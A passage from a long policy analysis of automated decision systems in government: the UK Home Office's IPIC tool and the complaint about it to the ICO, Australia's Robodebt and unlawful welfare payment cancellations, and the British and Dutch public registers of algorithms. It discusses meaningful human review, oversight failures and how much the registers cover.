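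A correct rejection, like an override in Anna's case, doesn't fix the record behind it. The Home Office had trouble getting records corrected after it launched Helios, a separate system that lets border officers search several watchlists, in October 2024. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. Helios users had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but at launch they had no dedicated way to do so. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

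Border officers had no working form for reporting errors until October 2025. By March 2026 they had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. These figures suggest that a year of few reported errors may only mean that staff had nowhere to report them, though they don't show how accurate IPIC's data are.

### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

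Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It covers IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes a 94-page submission in which Privacy International asks for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. The group estimates that the two tools have probably made recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

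The Home Office used the tagging tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. If each review took half an hour, two full-time officials could handle them, so the number of cases would be a poor excuse for hurrying. A comparable figure for IPIC would show how many caseworkers the Home Office needs for proper review.

The claim about human oversight is more cautious than some of the campaign's language. In its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International argues that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions, and blames both inconsistent guidance and the design of the interface. Its evidence includes separate IPIC manuals for managers and caseworkers and several training guides. Manuals can show what the software encourages caseworkers to do, but not how often they do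 it.

The ICO could find a breach without ruling on human review, because several of the other claims don't depend on what caseworkers do. Privacy International says that the Home Office gives migrants too little information, keeps some data too long and reuses data for purposes incompatible with the original ones. It also says that the Home Office did no data protection impact assessment for the tagging tool and that the one it did for IPIC was unlawful. In an earlier case, also prompted by Privacy International, the ICO acted against the Home Office's GPS tagging scheme because the department had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking would be.

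In the freedom of information case, before this complaint, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a person considers each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also says that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate actions. More recently, the department responded to a report by another campaign group, the Open Rights Group, that discussed IPIC among other Home Office tools. It said that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News's *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which cites the Guardian.

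The absence of acceptance targets counts in the Home Office's favour, because such targets would be strong evidence that review wasn't independent. But a target for the number of cases completed, or a large backlog, could also create pressure to accept the tool's recommendations.

The complaint has no known outcome. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the ICO was investigating, and Privacy International's page about the case lists no decision. After the Helios reprimand, which does not concern IPIC, an ICO spokesperson said only that the regulator was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

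### What UK law means by meaningful human involvement

While the complaint was pending, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Under the first, Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

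The Data Protection Act 2018 contains a parallel test for law enforcement, now in force in an amended form. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a decision is significant only if it has adverse effects. Anyone judging the human's role must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of matters such as a person's health, behaviour or movements. The human may have less to contribute when a machine has done more of the evaluation.

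Parliament largely left it to the regulator, the ICO, to define "meaningful". The ICO intends its March draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to feed into a statutory code of practice. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In the accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use that power to settle a dispute like this one without new evidence about what reviewers do.

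In most cases, a decision that fails the test is no longer unlawful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Strict limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. IPIC draws on health data, so the Home Office could still be acting unlawfully if a significant decision turned out to be solely automated.

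The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Privacy International complained under the old Article 22. The ICO might therefore have to assess earlier use of IPIC under the old rules and current use under the new ones.

### Whether IPIC passes

The ICO would first have to identify a decision. The Home Office could reasonably argue that putting a case near the top of a list isn't one if the caseworker then assesses the case independently. But according to Wiggin, the draft guidance interprets "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, and accepting that someone's return is appropriate might qualify. Whether the decision is significant depends on what follows. Detention or removal is plainly significant, while a recommendation to update an address probably isn't.

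Chambers' article for employers, *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean*, explains that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On paper, IPIC does well by this standard, because caseworkers can reject a recommendation, and even an accepted one has no effect until someone enters it in the main system.

The Act refers to involvement in taking the decision, so authority that nobody uses would not be enough. A caseworker who opens the file and checks that no appeal is pending has been involved even if she then accepts the recommendation, but one who accepts 40 recommendations in 10 minutes has not. The same software could therefore pass the test in one team and fail it in another, which fits Privacy International's claim about "certain cases". So a general assurance that staff consider every recommendation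 cannot settle whether the test is met.

Whether IPIC profiles people is also disputed. The Home Office says it doesn't, and the ICO accepted this in 2024 after reading the withheld material in full. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep documents secret, not whether the tool complied with data protection law. The Home Office also says that IPIC "is not trained", but that doesn't rule out profiling, because fixed rules can evaluate a person too. A rule that ranked people by their medical history and GPS movements would probably count as profiling, though one that checks for a pending appeal hardly does.

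On the available evidence, Privacy International has shown that the interface makes it easier for caseworkers to agree with a recommendation than to disagree, and the Home Office has shown that caseworkers can reject recommendations. Neither has shown whether caseworkers consider recommendations before approving them, or whether they use their power to reject them well.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

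Rejection rates would help if the Home Office split them by type of recommendation. Suppose caseworkers reject 600 of 10,000 recommendations, or 6%. They might be rejecting 6% of each type, or they might be rejecting 80 of 8,000 minor recommendations (1%) and 520 of 2,000 recommendations to consider return (26%). The second pattern would suggest that they review the serious cases carefully, but the overall rate is the same for both.

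The ICO would also need to know how long caseworkers spend on each case, what happens after they accept a recommendation, and how many actions the Home Office later reverses. An invented example of two teams, each with 1,000 recommendations to consider someone's return, shows how to read these figures together.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Typical time per case | 40 seconds | 9 minutes |
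| Accepted and entered in the main system | 965 | 800 |
| Later reversed because the selection was wrong | 97 | 8 |

Both teams reject 3% of the tool's recommendations. Team 1 barely has time to read a file, enters nearly every action it accepts into the main system, and has to reverse about 10% of those it enters. Team 2 spends far longer on each case and reverses 1%. It also leaves 170 accepted actions out of the main system. The entry step is a real check if staff dropped those actions after a second look, but not if they are only waiting in a backlog.

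The number of reversals will understate the number of errors, because someone who has already left the country or has no lawyer may never challenge the action. Some reversals reflect new facts that no caseworker could have known. The ICO would have to read a sample of the files to separate those cases from mistakes in the original review.

The Home Office's published answers to the ICO include none of these figures for IPIC. It defends its secrecy by arguing that people who knew the criteria could make their cases a low priority and avoid enforcement. Privacy International replies that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches the recommendation. The Home Office has a fair point about exact conditions and filters, since someone who knew that a missing passport lowered their priority could choose not to produce one. The argument is much weaker for a rejection rate or a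 typical review time, because knowing these would not help anyone avoid selection.

Publication would let migrants' lawyers and Parliament judge the answer for themselves. Privacy International wants the Home Office to use the government's existing template for transparency records. But the ICO can investigate without publication. In the freedom of information case, it served the Home Office with an information notice to get a response, then examined the redacted passages in private. It could demand IPIC's logs and a sample of accepted cases in the same way.

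## Australia's automated welfare debts and payment cancellations

Australia's welfare administration unlawfully took money from people through two automated systems, neither of which relied on machine learning. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared two databases and used simple division. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, applies fixed penalty rules to job seekers who miss appointments or other requirements. Official investigators have examined both systems, so far more is publicly known about these failures than about how the Home Office uses IPIC.

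### From annual income to a debt notice

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covers a whole year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from the tax office evenly over the fortnights of the year. The system then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight in which the person had received one. If the new amount was lower than what the person had received, the difference became a debt.

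Suppose Maya earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$2,275 that she does not owe.

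The tax record and Maya's declarations are both correct. The error comes from treating a yearly total as evidence of what she earned in particular fortnights, much as Anna's ministry treated one month of back pay as evidence of her normal income.

People with the same tax record can have very different debts. In this table, three people each earn A$13,000 in a year and declare all of it correctly. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, also an invented figure.

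| Earnings during the year | Correct reduction in benefits | Reduction after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$500 every fortnight, on benefits all year | A$4,550 | A$4,550 | A$0 |
| A$1,000 for 13 fortnights, then 13 on benefits with no earnings | A$0 | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |
| A$6,500 in each of two fortnights, on benefits all year | A$1,200 | A$4,550 | A$3,350 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the first person, and nothing in the annual figure distinguishes her from the other two. Averaging can also understate a real debt. If someone receives benefits for all 26 fortnights, earns A$1,000 in half of them and declares none of it, the true debt is A$5,525, but averaging produces A$4,550.

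Income averaging assumes steady earnings, which is a poor assumption for people on benefits. An expert who reported to the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging doesn't suit people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. He found the method completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

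### The missing check

The government matched welfare records with other data before Robodebt, but the new scheme lacked human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Officials no longer checked what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights before the department claimed a debt. In Maya's case, one payslip showing when her job ended would have been enough for that check.

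The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Her report identifies the removal of "the human element" at the outset as a key factor in the harm.

Without that check, recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue in an opinion piece that such systems reverse the burden of proof, and that people with little time, money or legal help suffer most. Someone who received a notice in 2016 about work in 2011 might need payslips from an employer that had since closed.

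Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or more than 350 people every working day. If an officer had needed three hours to obtain and compare each person's payslips, the department would have needed about 150 officers for this work. That would have been costly, but the average debt was roughly A$4,000, so spending three hours checking one was not absurd. A proper check would also have eliminated many of the debts, and with them much of the money the scheme appeared to recover.

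Not everyone who received a debt notice paid, but The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that witnesses at the inquiry included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

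### Warnings before launch and appeals afterwards

Officials raised the legal problem before Robodebt started. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services raised concerns with the Department of Human Services about the need for new legislation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a minute that mentioned a possible need to change the law. But the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. Cabinet, which could have rejected the scheme, did not have the information that would have given it a reason to do so.

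After the scheme launched, people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia says many decisions at the tribunal's first level rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. A department that collected these decisions would have noticed that it kept losing on the same ground, which is evidence of a problem with the method as well as with the individual debts.

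By the end of 2016, the scheme was also under heavy public criticism, but the government waited until November 2019 to announce that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and wiped every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

### When "must" became "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework governs what happens when a job seeker on benefits fails to meet a "mutual obligation", such as attending an appointment or applying for a set number of jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules. Contracted employment service providers record failures, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties.

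A job seeker with five recorded failures to meet requirements in six months can enter the Penalty Zone if Services Australia judges that the person was capable of meeting them. In that zone, the next failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, and a second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, the job seeker loses the benefit and has to wait four weeks and reapply.

Until April 2022, if an officer found no reasonable excuse for the third failure, the law required the officer to cancel the benefit. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

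*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that neither the software nor the procedures changed. As soon as an officer recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for the third failure, the system cancelled the payment, and the officer had no chance to decide against it. Officers didn't consider the second question on their own either.

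Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful payment cancellations affecting 964 people. According to a second report on the same events, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of those affected were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% of people using the relevant employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

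Unlike Robodebt, this process had an official who looked at each case. Over the same period, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone. After talking to the job seekers, officers rejected 27% of the reports for sensible reasons, including illness, bereavement and confusion about the date of an appointment. Despite these checks, all 985 cancellations were still unlawful, because the officers had answered only one of the two questions that the law now required.

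### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR saw the amendment as better legal support for existing practice. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to how the amendment would affect automated cancellations.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met within four days. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not supposed to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The Ombudsman could find no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that processes would not change.

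Later quality checks were badly suited to finding the error because software could pass them while correctly applying an outdated rule. DEWR tested whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that it also tested the software against the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a legal basis, but its staff also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

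The system also had ordinary programming errors. In April 2020, DEWR's technical staff found one that had been keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long since 2018. That error and a similar one found in 2021 affected 1,165 job seekers. The fixes for those two caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. In these cases, unlike the unlawful cancellations, the software departed from DEWR's own rules, so a good software test could have caught the errors.

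DEWR later hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the system, which resulted in DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Deloitte concluded the software had become increasingly unstable and its logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law. Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

### Ten months between the warning and the pause

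Outside lawyers discovered the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning.

If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, around 350 happened during those ten months. The Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but thinks it knew enough to do so after the March draft. He says DEWR passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. That criticism seems fair, because someone who keeps a payment for a few extra months costs the government a modest sum, while someone who wrongly loses it may be unable to pay rent. A stopping rule agreed in advance could have settled in September whether to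 pause.

Even then, the pause covered only one kind of cancellation. Another 45 people lost payments automatically because they had failed to "reconnect" with employment services within four weeks. DEWR did not pause cancellations under that provision until 24 September 2024. It paused cancellations for "unemployment failures", such as losing a job through misconduct, on 5 March 2025, and payment reductions for persistent failures the next day.

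DEWR made no public announcement when the cancellations stopped in July 2024. It briefed the Ombudsman that November, and its secretary, the department's most senior official, spoke about the problem in parliament in February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia had sent at least one job seeker a letter warning that another failure could lead to cancellation.

The number of people affected may be much higher than 964. The second Ombudsman report notes concerns about the separate reconnection cancellations and cites a Guardian article on an analysis that found more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. The Ombudsman has not confirmed that figure.

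### Payment suspensions continued

By August 2025, all reductions and cancellations for mutual obligation failures were on hold, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Suspensions, which temporarily stop a payment, continued. ACOSS (2025), the national body for community welfare organisations, said suspensions affected nearly 240,000 people every three months and wanted the government to end them.

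A suspension is less severe than a cancellation because the job seeker gets the full payment once they meet a new requirement or give a valid reason. But the benefit is below the poverty line, so even a short delay can cause them to miss a bill. In the year to June 2024, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Only 6,895 of those people later received a financial penalty.

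Most job seekers have five business days to respond before a suspension begins, but those in the Penalty Zone lose access to their payment immediately. Services Australia later rejected 27% of the Penalty Zone failures it investigated, accepting that roughly 4,900 of them should not have counted. The people affected had probably already gone without money while they explained themselves.

The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review immediate suspension, ideally giving people in the Penalty Zone five days as well. Services Australia did not accept this, saying the policy belonged to DEWR. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department".

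### A single case and the whole flow

The officials who reviewed individual cases and anyone who traced the process from beginning to end would have found different problems.

| | Reviewing one case | Tracing the whole flow |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A payslip contradicts the averaged income | The system applies averaging to people whose earnings vary |
| Unlawful cancellations | The job seeker has or lacks a reasonable excuse | The law requires two judgements, but the software records only one |
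| Entry to the Penalty Zone | The provider's notes omit an illness or family crisis | Many providers' decisions fail on review |

Without opening individual files, an investigator could have found a sign of the problem by counting how often officers found no reasonable excuse for a third failure but did not cancel the payment. Before April 2022, that count should have been zero. The amendment then gave officers discretion to leave the payment in place, so this should sometimes have happened, but the software made it impossible. A count of zero after a few hundred cases under the new law would have been a good reason to check whether officers were able to use that discretion.

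However, that person could not have told whether a particular job seeker was ill, and the providers' records often wouldn't have helped. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers at risk of entering the Penalty Zone and found that 51% were not capable of meeting their requirements. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. Officers learned this by asking, so removing them would have made the decisions worse.

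In the examples the Ombudsman reviewed, the result depended most on whether job seekers could speak up for themselves in those conversations and were willing to tell a stranger about their lives. Services Australia objected that the draft report gave too little weight to the earlier chances people have to explain their circumstances. That is a reasonable point about the framework's design, but those earlier chances help less when the provider's notes are too thin for the next official to see what the person said.

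DEWR also lacked some of the data needed to oversee the whole process. It could not reliably tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or the outcomes of complaints about providers. It first said it had an app that flagged warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the penalties a provider recorded, but later admitted the app was unfinished.

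### Reforms and their status in 2026

The agencies have agreed to clarify who checks how new laws affect automated systems, and to train staff in the legal requirements for using discretion. In its December 2025 budget update, the government announced A$44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, with some for system repairs and compensation. The Point (2026) quotes the promise that officials will "comprehensively" consider a person's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment because of a mutual obligation failure.

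In August 2026, DEWR's current secretary, Duggan, announced that the Targeted Compliance Framework would gradually return to full operation (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). According to People Matters, paused provisions will return over the rest of 2026 and into early 2027, but only once Duggan is satisfied that the process and software comply with the law. DEWR expects penalties for persistent failures, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful, to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

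The Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for technology in employment services, is still a draft more than four years after Parliament made it compulsory. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to make these rules, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR postponed them after the Robodebt inquiry so they would fit with a wider government policy on automation. It consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is considering the responses.

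Compensation has been slow too. DEWR first decided to pay only people who would have kept their benefits if an officer had exercised the discretion lawfully. Based on its own records, it recommended payment for 603 people and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and 37 of them succeeded. By 1 December 2025, after a further check of its records, it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them a total of about A$873,000.

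More than two-thirds of those who replied received compensation, which suggests that some of the 307 who didn't reply also had valid claims. However, people with stronger evidence were probably more likely to respond. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the approach unfair because it made job seekers find old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. In 2026, DEWR was preparing a further compensation process.

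The promised human decision-makers should be easy to provide for cancellations. Spending two hours on each of the 985 cases would have taken 1,970 hours over 27 months, a little over half of one officer's working time. The promise covers only reductions and cancellations, not suspensions, which would be much harder to staff. Even a six-minute check of each suspension issued in 2023–24 would have taken about 137,000 hours, or the work of roughly 90 full-time officers.

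## Public registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

An official who doesn't know that a system exists can't monitor or stop it. A government with hundreds of systems can easily lose track of some, so several governments have set up registers, which list the AI or algorithmic systems that public bodies use.

People want registers of government AI systems for three reasons. Journalists, campaign groups and the people affected want to know how the government makes decisions. A central overseer responsible for systems across departments wants to find those that share a model, a supplier or a source of data. And when a system goes wrong, somebody needs to know whom to call to stop it. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands both designed their registers mainly to inform the public, which affects how well they serve the other two purposes.

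### Which tools need a British record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on the government's website. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts directly with the public. The duty begins once a tool reaches the pilot stage. Departments should update the record when they retire a tool.

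Sorting or scoring cases before a person decides counts as significant influence, so the Home Office's IPIC tool seems to qualify. It is less clear whether Robodebt would, because the policy covers "complex algorithms" and Robodebt's calculations were mostly division. But the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), treats how a tool is used as more relevant than how complex it is, and public bodies have registered tools as simple as a mortgage repayment calculator.

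Whether software needs a record depends on how it is used. A department that uses text recognition to digitise its archives doesn't need a record. It does need one if it uses the same software to read application forms, because the software may misread some people's handwriting and spoil their applications. No record is needed when civil servants use Microsoft Copilot to summarise their own meetings.

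One of the policy's exclusions could leave out tools whose errors spread to other systems. The policy's examples of tools that probably need no record include an algorithm that decides whether several entries belong to the same person, perhaps to clean up a database. Suppose such an algorithm merges Anna's tax record with that of another woman who has the same name and birthday, and the housing system then refuses Anna because of the other woman's income. The department may never have registered the matching tool, because it made no decision about Anna, even though it caused the error. A department could still register such a tool voluntarily, since the policy stresses context, but an overseer tracing a recommendation flow would need it registered in every case.

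The rules also leave out many bodies that make decisions about individuals. Arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies at some distance from ministers, are covered only if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and the police can choose whether to publish. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request reported that the police had submitted two records.

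### A record for a fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent and sends the riskiest to an official. The table summarises the DWP's public record of the model, *DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model*, from December 2025.

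| Subject | What the department disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model uses live claims and learned from the outcomes of past advances | The datasets, their size and their completeness |
| Model | A classifier that gives a probability of fraud, about three times as effective as random selection | The version, the architecture and the underlying fraud rates |
| Human role | An official reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it | How many requests officials review, and what training they get |
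| Appeal | Claimants can appeal through the normal process | Whether claimants learn that a model selected them |
| Owner | The head of the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service | Who can switch the model off, and how quickly |

The department withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. One of them is the model's name, although the department gives it in another field.

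The description of the human role is much more useful. Reviewers receive a mix of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, and the department doesn't tell them the risk rating or even that a model made the referral. This is a good defence against automation bias, because reviewers can't defer to a score they haven't seen. It also lets the department compare what officials find in the two groups. However, a reviewer who doesn't know why she has a file may not know where to look for the problem.

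Readers have to compare several fields to understand the process accurately. The department states under appeals that a human makes every payment decision, but under model performance it compares delays with those for requests "that are approved automatically". Both statements make sense if people handle the possible refusals and software handles the easy approvals, but only the second shows that some people get an advance without an official looking at the request.

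"Three times as effective" is also hard to interpret without the fraud rate. If officials find fraud in 2% of the control group, they find it in 6% of the requests the model flags, and 94 out of every 100 flagged claimants are honest. If they find it in 10% of the control group, 70 out of 100 are honest. The harm to honest claimants may be modest, since the median delay for flagged requests that officials later approve is one day longer than for automatic approvals. But some people will wait much longer than the median, and they are asking for an advance because they need money quickly.

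The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found "minimal concerns" of discrimination in July 2025. The department nevertheless announced in the assessment that it would retrain the model, partly because of statistical disparities. The model's register record, published five months later, did not confirm the retraining, and the department withheld the version number, so outside readers can't tell whether the assessment describes the model now in use.

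### Enforcement through spending approval

No law requires a British department to publish a record. The government relies instead on its spending controls, under which departments need central approval for some digital projects. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that the government added the ATRS to these controls in February 2025. A year later, the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in a written answer that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool covered by the rules (Murray, *Government Departments*, 2026).

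The guidance for departments is less strict. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams going through the process must explain how they will comply only if their request has a high risk rating or falls into the category for closest control. Answering that they won't comply "will not lead to an automatic rejection", but they must give a reason. A team can also satisfy the requirement by showing that it plans to publish later.

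Even strict spending controls would miss changes that need no new money. If a supplier updates its model under an existing contract, or a department turns on an AI feature in software it already pays for, no funding request reaches the centre.

The DWP's record shows how long publication can take. In May 2023, when the model was still in trials, an MP asked about it, and the minister Pursglove (2023) replied in *Universal Credit*. In April 2025, more than a year after records became compulsory, Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, told another MP that the department was still finalising its records. The department published this one in December, 31 months after the first question, and for much of that time it was using the model to help decide whose payments to delay.

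### The missing total

The British government has no central count of the AI tools it uses. Asked for the number in live use, Murray replied on 24 February 2026 that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". On 13 February, Murray had pointed to the ATRS when an MP asked whether his department maintained a register of AI systems. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, also referred an MP to the published records when asked which language models the public sector used.

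The number of records has grown quickly, but official counts don't always agree. The Government Digital Service, whose team runs the scheme, counted 59 in May 2025 in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Six months later, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave the total as "over 36". In a more thorough outside count for Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, researchers downloaded every record and found 136, from 73 public bodies. The DWP and the technology department had the most, with six each.

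Only a separate count of the department's tools could show whether six is too few, though it seems a small number for a department that runs the country's benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. It calls this "a full picture", which is too generous, because the target excluded arm's-length bodies and any tools identified after March, and it depended on each department's own search. A department with 30 relevant tools that had found only 10 could meet the target by publishing 10 records.

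### The Dutch register and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits, often in full because of a small mistake on a form. Families lost their savings and in some cases their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

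Harsh laws and hostile officials caused much of the damage, but an algorithm helped choose whom to investigate. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that it treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official had to review the applications with the highest scores, but got no explanation of why a score was high and so lacked the information to disagree with it.

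In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents couldn't challenge a model they didn't know about, and members of parliament couldn't ask about it. Politicians and campaigners afterwards pressed for a public list of the algorithms the state uses, and the government opened one in December 2022. It covers algorithms in general, including simple rules, and both municipalities and ministries can add entries.

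In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public spending auditor, published a survey of AI use in 70 central government organisations. The organisations reported 433 systems, including experiments. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the public register.

At the time, no general law required organisations to register their algorithms, so most of the missing entries broke no rule. Some of the unlisted systems were probably too minor or too experimental to be worth listing, but an organisation that hasn't assessed a system's risks can't reliably say that it is minor. The 5% figure dates from the register's second year, when it was voluntary. The register has grown since, and EU law will make registration compulsory for some high-risk systems.

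The Court of Audit's method is useful for any government with a register. The court asked organisations which AI systems they had and compared their answers with the public register to measure how much was missing. A count of entries doesn't measure that. The British government has published no equivalent comparison, so its coverage might be much better than the Dutch figure or only somewhat better.

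An entry also doesn't show that a system works. In 2022, the Court of Audit examined nine Dutch government algorithms in detail and found that six failed basic requirements, for example on bias or security. Auditors have to examine a system to find such failures, though a register helps them choose which systems to examine.

### What the public can learn

Suppose eight public bodies use the same supplier's language model to summarise letters and applications. An update makes the model leave out some dates, so a summary may no longer show that a claimant sent her medical report before the deadline. An official reads the summary and refuses her claim.

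If the claimant finds the department's entry, she can learn that software summarises her letters, that an official makes the decision, and how to appeal. That could be enough for her to ask whether the official read the original letter. The entry would not mention the fault, because the British template has no field for current problems. The template covers risks and how the department reduces them, usually in general terms.

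Few claimants will consult the register themselves. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes research in which members of the public showed little interest in looking for such information but wanted specialists to be able to examine it for them. This division of labour is reasonable and is roughly how the British register works in practice. The 94-page complaint about IPIC shows how much campaigners can do with official documents, and how long they may have to fight for them when the register has no record of a system.

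A partial register still has some value for this purpose, because each good entry helps the people affected by that system, whether or not the government has registered the others. But readers may mistake the register for a complete one and conclude that a department doesn't use a tool it hasn't registered.

### Finding every department with the same model

A central overseer who hears about the missing dates needs to find all eight users of the model quickly. The British website, *Algorithmic transparency records*, has filters for organisation, organisation type, area of government, tool capability, phase, region and date, but none for model, supplier or dataset.

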